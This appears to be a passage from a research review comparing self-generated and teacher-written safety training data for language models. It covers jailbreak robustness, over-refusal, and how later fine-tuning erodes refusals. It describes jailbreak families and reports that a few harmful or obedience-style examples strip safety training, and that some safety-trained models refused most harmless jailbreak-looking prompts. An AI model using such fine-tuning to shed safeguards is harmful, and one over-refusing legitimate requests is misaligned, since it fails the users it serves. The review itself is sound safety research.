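| Own answers, with the instruction (ThinkSafe) | 4.5% |

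Switching from the teacher's answers to the model's own lowered the average by about 8 points, and adding the instruction lowered it by another 17. About two thirds of ThinkSafe's lead over SafeChain therefore came from the instruction. This split is approximate because filtering a different model's answers leaves a different set of prompts. Without the instruction, training on the model's own answers did less damage than training on the teacher's, but it did not make the model safer than before training.

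Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Defense*, found a similar result with another method and another judge, GPT-4o. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rank its own answers, then trained it on the best ones. The share of safe responses to WildJailbreak's harmful prompts rose only from 42.4% to 42.9%. In the method they propose, the model first studied ten example prompts, five harmful and five harmless, and wrote guidelines for telling them apart. It then answered about 5,000 new prompts using those guidelines. Training on a selection of these answers, followed by DPO, raised the safe share to 76.7%. The share of harmless prompts it handled without refusing fell only from 94.3% to 92.4%.

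In both experiments, a model needed extra guidance to write better answers than usual. Once Qwen3-8B had the instruction to refuse, the safety filter removed only 0.16% of its answers to harmful prompts, compared with 12.86% for the weaker DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B.

The reasoning in the refusals also mattered for some models. When Lee and colleagues removed it and kept only the final refusals, the safety average of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B (lower is safer) rose from 29.5% to 44.4%, about where it had been before training. But on Qwen3-0.6B the average improved slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%.

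Having the model write new answers throughout training made little difference to safety in an experiment by Lee and colleagues, although this protects a model's other abilities in some experiments on forgetting. Qwen3-0.6B wrote the answers, and a frozen copy, given the same instruction, corrected them token by token. The safety average was 28.9%, compared with 29.65% for ThinkSafe, and average accuracy on reasoning tests was 45.7%, compared with 43.97%. The run took 37.2 hours, while ThinkSafe took about three.

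### Teacher answers that make a model less safe

SafeChain's poor average comes mainly from plain requests. Training on it raised Qwen3-8B's harmful-response rate on StrongReject from 4.47% to 38.95%, even though the rate on jailbreaks fell slightly. *STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on Qwen3-14B, whose share of safe answers to the plain requests in AdvBench dropped from 97.9% to 80.4% after training on SafeChain.

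An answer can pass a safety filter without being a refusal. If a teacher often gives careful, partial help with borderline requests, a weaker student may learn to help but not to be careful. This would explain why a teacher's safe answers can produce unsafe behaviour in a student, though neither experiment tested it directly.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, provide some evidence for it. They collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three smaller models on them. The test used 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages. The teacher's own attack success rate was 3.1%, but all three students became less safe:

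- Gemma-2-2B went from 5.0% to 21.6%.
- Qwen3-8B went from 5.7% to 8.3%.
- Llama-3-8B went from 12.5% to 13.9%, a change small enough to be chance.

Another model graded a third of o1-mini's answers as "boundary" cases, which are safe but discuss the sensitive subject instead of declining. When Zhang and colleagues removed these answers, attack success fell below its starting point for two of the three students. They had not filtered o1-mini's answers for safety, so the training data may also have included a few harmful ones. They did not train any student on its own answers, so the experiment shows that teacher data can backfire but not that self-generated data would have avoided the problem.

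### Teachers with the same instructions

For a fairer comparison, Lee and colleagues gave the teacher the same instruction to refuse and had models from different families write training data for each other. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B became safer with another model's answers than with its own. Its safety average, where lower is safer, fell by 14.3 points after training on refusals by Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 8.0 points after ordinary ThinkSafe, which uses the model's own answers.

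Reasoning ability, however, fell in every such exchange. In the worst reported case, Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B's data. This pattern fits the KL lemma behind ThinkSafe, which predicts that a model will change less when trained on its own answers. The lemma does not predict whether the model will be safer.

Wu and colleagues ran a larger comparison. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model a list of safety rules and had it reason about them while answering 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and 1,000 general ones. They then filtered its answers and trained the model on those that remained, without showing it the rules. They also collected answers from three much larger teachers, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Kimi-K2-Thinking, using the same rules.

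STAR-S, the full method (unrelated to STAR-1), adds three steps to the basic self-generated version. The model sometimes has to continue from a flawed piece of its own earlier reasoning and correct it. If it still fails to refuse, it gets a hint that the request is harmful. The improved model then writes a second round of training data for the original model.

The table gives harmful-response rates for two models. The average covers six jailbreak benchmarks and is recalculated from the individual scores. CodeChameleon, one of the six, encrypts the request and hides it in a programming task.

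| Source of training answers | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B: average | WildJailbreak | CodeChameleon | Qwen3-14B: average | WildJailbreak | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 69% | 87% | 79% | 57% | 96% |
| Own answers, basic version | 19% | 11% | 39% | 13% | 4% | 34% |
| GLM-4.5 | 11% | 11% | 28% | 13% | 8% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 7% | 8% | 12% | 10% | 7% | 29% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 13% | 13% | 18% | 11% | 12% | 17% |
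| Own answers, STAR-S | 6% | 3% | 10% | 4% | 2% | 5% |

With the same rules and a single round, training R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on any of the three teachers' answers made it safer on average than training it on its own. For Qwen3-14B, the averages were close. On WildJailbreak, which also supplied the training prompts, the basic self-generated version did about as well as the teachers' versions for one model and better than all three for the other. On CodeChameleon and Salad-Attack (a mix of automated and hand-written jailbreaks), all three teachers' versions did better for both models.

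This is the best evidence in these experiments that self-generated data can make a model look robust on familiar jailbreaks while leaving it weaker on unfamiliar ones. But the teachers were also far more capable, and their better reasoning could explain the gap. Showing that self-generation itself is the cause would require comparing the model's own answers with those of an equally capable teacher.

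STAR-S removed the weakness without a teacher. It had the lowest average for both models and the lowest rate on CodeChameleon. But the comparison favours self-generation, because the teachers did not get the flawed reasoning, the hints or the second round. The results show that a model's own answers can be good enough if it has to practise recovering from its mistakes, but not whether they are better than a teacher's in general.

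### Fewer harmful answers, more needless refusals

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, looked for prompts that a model answers safely only some of the time. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak 64 times each, and three safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful. The model never gave a harmful answer to 2,607 of the prompts and gave only harmful answers to 5. Gupta and colleagues paired each of the other 2,388 prompts, which drew both safe and harmful answers, with one of the model's own safe answers.

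They then trained the model on half of these pairs, either the half with the highest failure rates or a random half. In two other versions, they alternated the pairs with an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, which the model had answered helpfully. They trained a control version on ordinary harmless prompts.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ASR on WildJailbreak | Refusal of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusal of ordinary harmless prompts |
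|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, with harmless prompts mixed in | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half, with harmless prompts mixed in | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on the hardest prompts cut attack success by four fifths, but the model learned to refuse almost anything that resembled a jailbreak. In the school-play example, it would probably refuse both the cruel joke and the scene in which the friends help. Fine-tuning in general was not the main cause, since the control raised refusal by only 10 points.

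If harmful and harmless jailbreak-style prompts were equally common, the version trained on the hardest half would refuse about 6.5 more harmless prompts for every harmful answer it avoided. Mixing in harmless prompts lowers that ratio to about 4.2 with the hardest half and 2.1 with the random half. Real users send far more harmless prompts than harmful ones, although few of the harmless ones look like jailbreaks. Whether the extra refusals are worthwhile depends on how much harm an answer could do.

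The two errors can also be combined into the share of prompts a model handles correctly, which *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* calls safety accuracy. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and counting any harmless reply to a harmful prompt as correct, the untreated model would score about 83%. The four versions trained on jailbreak prompts would all score lower, between 57% and 81%.

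The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed the same pattern more strongly. Attack success fell from 20.1% to 1.1% with the hardest half, while refusal of harmless jailbreak-style prompts rose from 14.3% to 90.0%.

The attack prompts all came from WildJailbreak, a curated set of attacks, though Gupta and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid using one. The model supplied the answers and the measure of difficulty. Developers would still need someone to collect examples of a new kind of jailbreak.

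The experiment had no teacher-written version, so it can't show whether self-generated answers cause more over-refusal than a teacher's would. Teacher data can cause it too. In Lee and colleagues' tests, STAR-1 raised Qwen3-0.6B's refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts from 5.2% to 22.4%, and DirectRefusal, which trains on existing refusals with a fixed line of reasoning, raised it to 83.6%.

ThinkSafe's over-refusal was low by comparison, at 6.4% on that model and 1.2% on Qwen3-8B. But XSTest's questions are short and plain, and a model that rarely refuses those may still often refuse harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. Gupta and colleagues' model refused 84% of such prompts and only 32% of ordinary harmless ones. Lee and colleagues did not test their models on harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks.

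### A model's own refusals against an older model's

A model that complies with a jailbreak prompt often refuses the same request when asked directly. Consistency training uses that refusal as the training answer for the jailbreak prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) built their training data by wrapping each of a set of harmful instructions from HarmBench in several jailbreaks, such as role-play. They kept the cases in which the model refused the plain instruction but complied with the wrapped one, which gave them between 830 and 1,330 examples per model.

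This method needs no instruction to refuse, because the model already refuses the plain request. It can't help with requests that the model would answer even without a jailbreak, and people still have to choose the requests and the disguises.

Irpan and colleagues compared this with the common industry practice of reusing safety data written by an older model. The older answers came from Gemma 2 for the Gemma 3 models and from Gemini 2.0 Flash for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tests used jailbroken requests from ClearHarm, human-labelled jailbreak attempts from WildGuardTest and harmless jailbreak-style prompts from WildJailbreak.

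| Model | Training answers | ASR on ClearHarm | ASR on WildGuardTest | Refusal of harmless jailbreak-style prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 88.8% | 51.4% | 1.9% |
| | Older model's | 3.9% | 18.7% | 18.1% |
| | Own | 33.7% | 20.3% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4% | 55.5% | 2.9% |
| | Older model's | 6.1% | 17.4% | 30.1% |
| | Own | 11.0% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 1.9% |
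| | Older model's | 11.2% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| | Own | 2.9% | 8.4% | 26.9% |

Attack success was lower for both Gemma models when they were trained on the older model's answers, but lower for Gemini 2.5 Flash when it was trained on its own. In all three cases, the version that resisted jailbreaks better also refused more harmless prompts, so the source of the answers may have changed how readily each model refuses without making it any better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

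The choice of training settings could have produced the same pattern. Irpan and colleagues trained each version at several learning rates and picked the one with the best balance of safety and helpfulness on separate test data. They report that other settings for Gemini 2.5 Flash gave smaller safety gains but less over-refusal. The last column covers only 105 harmless prompts, so its refusal rates are uncertain by several points in either direction.

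Models trained on their own refusals scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than models trained on an older model's refusals. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that training a model on its own data tends to preserve its other abilities.

Irpan and colleagues also tried DPO, using the model's refusal of the plain request as the chosen answer and its harmful reply to the jailbreak as the rejected one. DPO made Gemini 2.5 Flash about as safe as ordinary consistency training did, with attack success rates of 3.5% and 8.1% on the two tests, but the model refused 36.2% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts.

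### What fixed test sets miss

Lee and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3 both to filter the training answers and to judge the trained models. The SGEAT experiments had the same weakness because they used Perspective API for both. Lee and colleagues checked whether this affected their results by filtering with a different classifier, WildGuard, and keeping Llama-Guard-3 as the judge. The harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak hardly changed, from 7.35% to 7.05% on Qwen3-8B and from 21.15% to 22.00% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B.

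Wu and colleagues used separate models for filtering and judging, so their result is unlikely to depend on one classifier's quirks, though two safety classifiers can share blind spots. Gupta and colleagues used the same three classifiers for both tasks.

Classifiers also make mistakes. Jiang and colleagues compared Llama-Guard with human labels on 272 answers from reasoning models and found that it matched them 88.2% of the time. It was the best of the four automatic judges they tested, but its 11.8% error rate is larger than the 7.35% that remained for Qwen3-8B after ThinkSafe. Such a judge can reliably detect a fall from 38% to 7%, but it can't reliably rank two models a few points apart, such as the STAR-1 and ThinkSafe versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B.

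Over-refusal rates can depend even on the template that surrounds each prompt. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, a Gemma 3 student model refused 10% of harmless requests with one template, while its teacher refused 32%. With another template, the student refused more than the teacher, 19.5% against 12%.

Results for the same dataset can differ even more between laboratories. After training on SafeChain, Qwen3-14B gave harmful answers to 38.5% of WildJailbreak prompts in Lee and colleagues' test, but to about 2% in Wu and colleagues' test. The training settings, test prompts and judges all differed, and the sources don't show which difference was responsible.

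A fixed benchmark also covers only the attacks its makers thought of. After training on STAR-1, Wu and colleagues' R1-Distill-Qwen-14B refused or safely answered every plain request in AdvBench but gave harmful answers to 76% of CodeChameleon's encrypted requests. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence generally succeed more often than fixed sets of prompts do.

Lee and colleagues warn against treating ThinkSafe models as robust to attack. They tested only single prompts, so their results don't cover attacks that build up to a harmful request over several turns, or models that act through software tools. Wu and colleagues did test tool use, where STAR-S raised Qwen3-14B's share of safe outcomes from 41.6% to 71.0%. Apart from Gemini 2.5 Flash, all the models trained in these experiments have 32 billion parameters or fewer.

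## Whether later fine-tuning undoes detoxification

The jailbreak tests left each model's weights unchanged. Later fine-tuning changes them, and it often brings back toxic text and harmful answers, even when the new data is harmless. The original safety data somewhat affects how much comes back. Nobody seems to have tested whether it matters who or what wrote that data.

### Toxic text after harmless fine-tuning

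Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, measured toxicity before and after further training. They took six small open models that Google, Meta and Microsoft had already tuned to follow instructions, and fine-tuned each with LoRA for a single pass through Dolly, the instruction dataset with human-written answers. Dolly contains no intentionally toxic material, unlike the text Xu and colleagues used to make a model toxic on purpose.

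The test used 2,400 prompts: 1,000 sampled at random from RealToxicityPrompts, 1,000 from its most severely toxic prompts, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion. Each model wrote one continuation of up to 50 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token, and a hate-speech classifier scored it. The table gives the share of continuations that scored above 0.5. These figures are much lower than the toxicity probabilities in the SGEAT experiments, where a prompt counted if at least one of its 25 continuations was toxic.

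| Model | All prompts: pretrained | All prompts: developer-tuned | All prompts: after Dolly | Severely toxic prompts: developer-tuned | Severely toxic prompts: after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.2% | 11.9% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% | 1.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 10.0% |
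| Phi-3-mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% | 6.3% | 10.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% | 6.8% | 11.1% |

Toxicity rose in five of the six models. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B lost nearly all the improvement their developers had made, and Gemma-2B ended up more toxic than its pretrained version. Llama-2-7B barely changed, but it was already the most toxic of the developer-tuned models and had the least improvement to lose.

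Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The models may forget their safety training, so each should drift back towards the toxicity of its pretrained version. Or they may pick up patterns from the new data, so all should drift towards a similar level. The figures fit the second explanation slightly better. Toxicity ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before the Dolly training and from 5.8% to 8.8% afterwards. Llama-2-7B also had the most toxic pretrained version but was the least toxic after the Dolly training. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only four pretrained models with one training run each.

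The two versions of each model differ only in the Dolly training, so the experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can raise toxicity. It doesn't show whether detoxification on self-generated text is easier to undo, because it didn't vary the developers' safety training.

### Fine-tuned models already in use

Hawkins and colleagues also ran the same prompts on two popular variants of each of the six developer-tuned models. Other people had fine-tuned these twelve variants from the developer-tuned models and shared them on Hugging Face, a site for distributing models. The variants had more than 60,000 downloads in total in the previous month, although a Chinese-language version of Llama-3.1-8B accounted for about two thirds of them.

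Eight of the twelve were more toxic than the model they started from, and four were less toxic. The purpose of the fine-tuning was a poor guide to the result:

- A Gemma-2B variant for customer support rose from 1.1% to 2.4%.
- An "uncensored" Llama-2-7B rose from 6.3% to 10.0%, but a Gemma-2-2B variant with a similar aim rose only from 0.6% to 0.8%.
- A variant of Phi-3-mini rose from 3.5% to 10.0%.
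- On severely toxic prompts, the Chinese-language Llama-3.1-8B rose from 7.2% to 10.2%, while a German-language version fell to 5.7%.

These comparisons are observational. Hawkins and colleagues did not have full information about the training data or methods, so they cannot say what caused any particular change. They also chose the variants by popularity, so eight out of twelve is a poor estimate for fine-tuned models in general. The results still show that toxicity can change a lot in models people download. None of the twelve came with published safety results, so users would have had no warning of such a change.

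### Refusals after harmful and harmless fine-tuning

The earlier evidence is about refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and Llama-2-7B-chat on their own machines. They tested both models on 330 harmful requests in eleven categories. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the attack success rate below is the share of answers that got the worst grade.

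| Later training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo: before | GPT-3.5 Turbo: after | Llama-2-7B-chat: before | Llama-2-7B-chat: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Alpaca is a dataset of instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model. The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which Qi and colleagues used both before and after fine-tuning.

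The developers of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-chat had put great effort into safety training, but fine-tuning on ten harmful examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals for less than $0.20. Training Llama-2-7B-chat on the same examples took five weight updates. Screening the data would not always have prevented this. Qi and colleagues also wrote ten conversations that encouraged obedience without any openly harmful content, and the moderation tools they tried flagged none of them. Training on these conversations raised the attack success rate to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2-7B-chat.

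The damage from harmless data was smaller and depended on the training settings. With Alpaca, larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened Llama-2-7B-chat's refusals more. More passes through the data did not always weaken them further. Qi and colleagues think a model trained for too long may also get worse at writing harmful answers.

Mixing safety examples into the new data helped, which fits Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's prediction that old behaviour lasts if some of the later data contains examples of it. When 100 safety examples were added to the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate after fine-tuning was 23.0% instead of 91.8%. When 250 were added to Alpaca, it was 21.8% instead of 31.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better. All of these rates are far above the model's rate before fine-tuning. The safety examples came from an existing dataset, whereas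 *GR-SAP* (2026) replays safety examples that the model generates itself.

Later work confirms the loss and shows how noisy the measurements are. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Dolly and on an equal-sized part of Alpaca. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. On 440 unsafe requests, harmful compliance rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending only on the seed.

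Fraser and colleagues call both models in this experiment instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the names that Meta and Mistral use for pretrained versions. If they used the pretrained versions, some of the low starting scores may reflect incoherent answers instead of refusals.

Fraser and colleagues also measured how toxic the models' answers were when they complied with requests for hate speech. After training on Dolly, Mistral's answers became more toxic on average, and its most toxic answers became much more toxic. Llama complied more often than before, but the average toxicity of its answers changed less. So a model can refuse less often without its language becoming much more toxic, and someone measuring only toxicity could miss the change.

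*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) reports that reformatting the answers in a harmless instruction dataset can either improve or worsen the safety of a model trained on it. As recently as 2026, *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, which proposes a defence for models that write code, described even limited harmful fine-tuning as a substantial threat to safety training.

### Safety data that resembles the later training data

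If later fine-tuning undoes safety training, the original safety data might affect how fast that happens. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals fade faster when the safety data resembles the fine-tuning data.

They measured resemblance with a model that could follow instructions but had no safety training. For each example, they recorded the model's internal activity at the last token of the answer, which is a long list of numbers, or vector. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. If f(a) is the vector for a safety example a, and b₁ to b_m are the examples in the later dataset, the score of a is:

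$$
s(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\bigl(f(a),\,f(b_j)\bigr)
$$

Hsiung and colleagues ranked about 7,700 safety examples by this score. They drew a high-similarity set from the top of the ranking, a low-similarity set from the bottom, and a third set at random. Each set contained either 1,000 or 5,000 examples. They trained pretrained models on general conversations plus one of these sets, then fine-tuned them on one of four datasets. Two were full-sized harmless datasets, Alpaca and SAMSum, the latter containing 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. The other two, 100 harmless requests for lists and 100 harmful examples, had been damaging in earlier experiments.

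The table gives Llama-2-7B's harmful-response rate with sets of 5,000, with no safety data, and with all the safety data.

| Later fine-tuning | No safety data | High similarity | Random | Low similarity | All safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Alpaca | 55.3% | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% | 32.3% |
| SAMSum | 55.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% | 29.7% |
| 100 list requests | 79.0% | 74.3% | 72.7% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
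| 100 harmful examples | 75.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% | 69.7% | 64.0% |

The low-similarity set did better than the high-similarity set in every row except the last. But with about 300 test prompts, the standard error of a difference between two rates near 40% is about 4 points, so none of these gaps is clearly larger than chance.

The results across models are much more convincing. Hsiung and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-2-13B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Across the four models, four later fine-tuning datasets and two set sizes, the low-similarity version gave fewer harmful answers in 31 of 32 comparisons, by 6.0 points on average.

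Most of that lead probably doesn't reflect durability, because on three of the four models the low-similarity version was already safer before any later fine-tuning. Averaged over all four, it started 4.5 points ahead, so only about 1.5 points of the lead appeared afterwards. Subtracting rates this way is crude, because harmful-response rates near 80% have little room to rise. Llama-2-7B gives the cleanest comparison, because its versions started within half a point of each other. After later fine-tuning, its low-similarity version led by an average of 2.6 points.

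Other choices mattered more. Using all the safety data instead of 5,000 random examples lowered the rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca by 9 points. Adding a small amount of safety data to the later training had a larger effect. Adding safety examples equal to 3% of SAMSum lowered the rate from 39.0% to 4.3% for the high-similarity version and from 35.7% to 2.0% for the low-similarity version.

The effect of harmful examples was much larger than any of these differences. In a run with models trained on 1,000 safety examples, five steps of harmful fine-tuning raised the rate from about 21% to 73% for the high-similarity version and 70% for the low-similarity one.

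Llama-2-7B-chat wrote the safety answers in every condition, so the experiment did not vary the author. But it suggests that the author could matter indirectly, by changing how closely the refusals resemble the later fine-tuning data. If a company fine-tunes a model on its customer-service records, for example, a refusal that kindly offers help with a quarrel may resemble those records more than a flat refusal does. On Hsiung and colleagues' account, fine-tuning would then undo the kind refusal faster, whether the model or a person wrote it.

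### Selecting safety data for durability

Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, tried to select lasting safety data without knowing what the later data would be. Their method gives each safety example a weight and adjusts the weights to solve:

$$
\min_{w}\; f\bigl(\theta_w - \alpha\,\nabla h(\theta_w)\bigr)
$$

Here θ_w is the model after training on the weighted safety examples, h is the loss on a small set of harmful examples, and f is the loss on safety examples held back from training. Subtracting α∇h(θ_w) simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning, so the method gives more weight to safety examples that leave the model able to refuse even after that step.

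To test the selection, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on the chosen safety examples, then on 1,000 further examples, which were school mathematics problems with 0% to 30% harmful examples mixed in. The safety examples came from either BeaverTails, a human-labelled collection with 11,604 examples, or RepNoise-Refusal, with 5,018. Each selection method kept about half of the collection. The table gives the harmful-response rate after both rounds of training.

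| Safety examples | BeaverTails: harmless later data | BeaverTails: 30% harmful | RepNoise-Refusal: harmless later data | RepNoise-Refusal: 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.5% | 65.1% | 2.3% | 54.0% |
| Random half | 59.7% | 68.7% | 3.4% | 56.6% |
| Half least similar to the later data | 76.0% | 76.4% | 4.9% | 57.4% |
| Half with the highest weights | 55.7% | 65.6% | 2.2% | 53.4% |

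Selection by weight beat random selection by about 3.5 points, averaged over all the mixtures of harmful data, which is a small gain in durability. It did about as well as using the full dataset and took less than half the training time, which is a useful saving.

The choice of dataset made a far larger difference. After later training on only harmless data, the model gave harmful answers 57.5% of the time with all of BeaverTails as its safety data and 2.3% with all of RepNoise-Refusal. When 30% of the later data was harmful, the gap shrank to 11 points. The choice of safety data can apparently matter a lot, but much less when some of the later data is harmful. However, Liu and colleagues took all these measurements after the later training. The BeaverTails models may have been much less safe to begin with, in which case the gap would not show that their safety training was less durable.

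The third row conflicts with Hsiung and colleagues' results. For BeaverTails, picking the safety examples least similar to the later data worked worst, and was 16 points worse than picking at random when the later data was harmless. Liu and colleagues conclude that dissimilarity alone is not enough in complex datasets. Data quality could explain the conflict. In the original BeaverTails, an example can be unlike the others because it is a bad example. Hsiung and colleagues replaced the original answers with new ones from a well-trained chat model, so even their most unusual examples were probably decent refusals.

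### Safety reflections during pretraining

The experiments described so far add safety after pretraining, but Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) added it during pretraining in *Beyond Safe Data*. They split pretraining documents into segments of around 100 words and inserted a short "safety reflection" after each one, which marks the segment as safe or names the kind of unsafe content in it. After each reflection that marked a segment as unsafe, they added the token that ends a model's output, then continued the document with its next segment. This was meant to teach the model to check its own text as it writes and to stop when the text becomes harmful.

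They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in this way and used the same format in its later instruction training. They compared it with a model that had the same training without reflections, and with SafeLM, a published model of the same size whose developers filtered and rewrote unsafe pretraining text. All three refused nearly all plain harmful requests at first.

After fine-tuning on harmful examples, attacks succeeded more than 75% of the time against both comparison models, but 7% of the time against the model with reflections. After fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, no attacks succeeded against the model with reflections.

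Two protective measures helped produce these low rates. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 examples from each model's earlier instruction training into the later data, but only the new model's examples contained reflections. They also changed the new model's chat template, the fixed text around each prompt, so that every answer had to begin with a reflection. Without these measures, the new model's attack success rate was 20.75% after the mathematics training and 79.50% after the harmful training. A company that runs fine-tuning as a service can enforce both measures, but anyone who has the weights can leave them out. Li and colleagues say their method does not solve that case.

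A small safety classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, wrote all the reflections, so the experiment isn't evidence for either self-generated or human-written text. Li and colleagues also trained a version that saw reflections only after pretraining. Both versions withstood harmless fine-tuning. Under harmful fine-tuning, the version that had learned to reflect late soon stopped, while the one that had practised since pretraining kept reflecting for longer. How early and how often a model practises a safety behaviour can therefore change how long the behaviour lasts, even when the same classifier writes all the safety labels.

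In a smaller experiment in the same work, Li and colleagues tested whether filtering makes a model permanently safe. They built an artificial world of drugs and outcomes and trained tiny models on text about it. Statements of a drug's effects counted as safe, even when the effects were dangerous, while statements that started from a dangerous outcome and named a drug to cause it counted as harmful. The filtered training data contained no harmful statements, and the models learned to refuse harmful requests. After harmless fine-tuning, they still complied with 43.2% of harmful requests, because they could work backwards from the safe statements.

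Removing every mention of a dangerous outcome brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Reflections reduced the rate to 2.2% without that drop in accuracy. Filtering a model's own answers has the same limitation, since removing harmful answers from the training set does not remove the knowledge the model would use to write them.

### The missing comparison

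A direct test would take two copies of one model, detoxify one on its own filtered answers and the other on human-curated answers, and then give both the same further training. Nobody seems to have published one. Comparing results from separate papers can't replace it, because their conditions differ too much. Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025), in *SafeTuneBed*, reviewed 24 recent methods for preserving safety during fine-tuning and found that over 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets not used for any other method.

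The closest experiment varies who wrote the later fine-tuning data, not who wrote the safety data. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then fine-tuned it on its answers. The model ended up much less harmful than when it was fine-tuned on the original answers. With its own answers to Dolly's questions, it was even safer after one pass than before fine-tuning, though it ended slightly less safe than it began. The training procedure was the same in both cases, so the damage must come mostly from content in the data that is new to the model. Fraser and colleagues describe the original answers as human-written, which is true of Dolly, but another model wrote Alpaca's. The Alpaca result therefore compares the model's own answers with another model's.

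This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to fine-tune a detoxified model on harmless data without losing its refusals. It is less consistent with Schaffelder and Gatt's experiment, in which training the smaller Llama chat model on its own answers made it more dangerous under jailbreak prompts. Schaffelder and Gatt counted only harmful answers that were also well written, while Fraser and colleagues counted any answer that gave substantial help with an unsafe request.

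Neither experiment shows how long self-generated refusals last. The informal argument about preserved harm depends on small changes being easy to reverse. If they are, these refusals should fade quickly. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) gives some evidence that training a model on its own text changes it less. In tests on LLaVA-CoT, a model that reasons about images, safety training on outside teachers' answers moved both the weights and the outputs away from the original model. But a bigger change doesn't necessarily last longer. Meta's safety training of Llama-2-7B-chat was a far larger effort than any of the self-generated methods, yet five updates on harmful examples undid half of it.

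Researchers also disagree about whether training a model on its own output reduces forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that training on fresh samples from the model protects old abilities, and their impact statement suggests this could help developers preserve safety behaviour during later fine-tuning. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compared fresh samples with fixed data, using the same learning rate and training objective, and found no consistent advantage in forgetting. The learning rate mattered more, as it did for refusals in Qi and colleagues' Alpaca runs. If that holds generally, the settings chosen for later training could easily matter more than where the refusals came from.

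López-Ávila and colleagues already have two of the models needed for a direct test. The two differ mainly in whether an outside model or the trained model itself wrote the harmless answers. Fine-tuning both further would be an easy first step, but a full test would also need a model trained on answers written by people.

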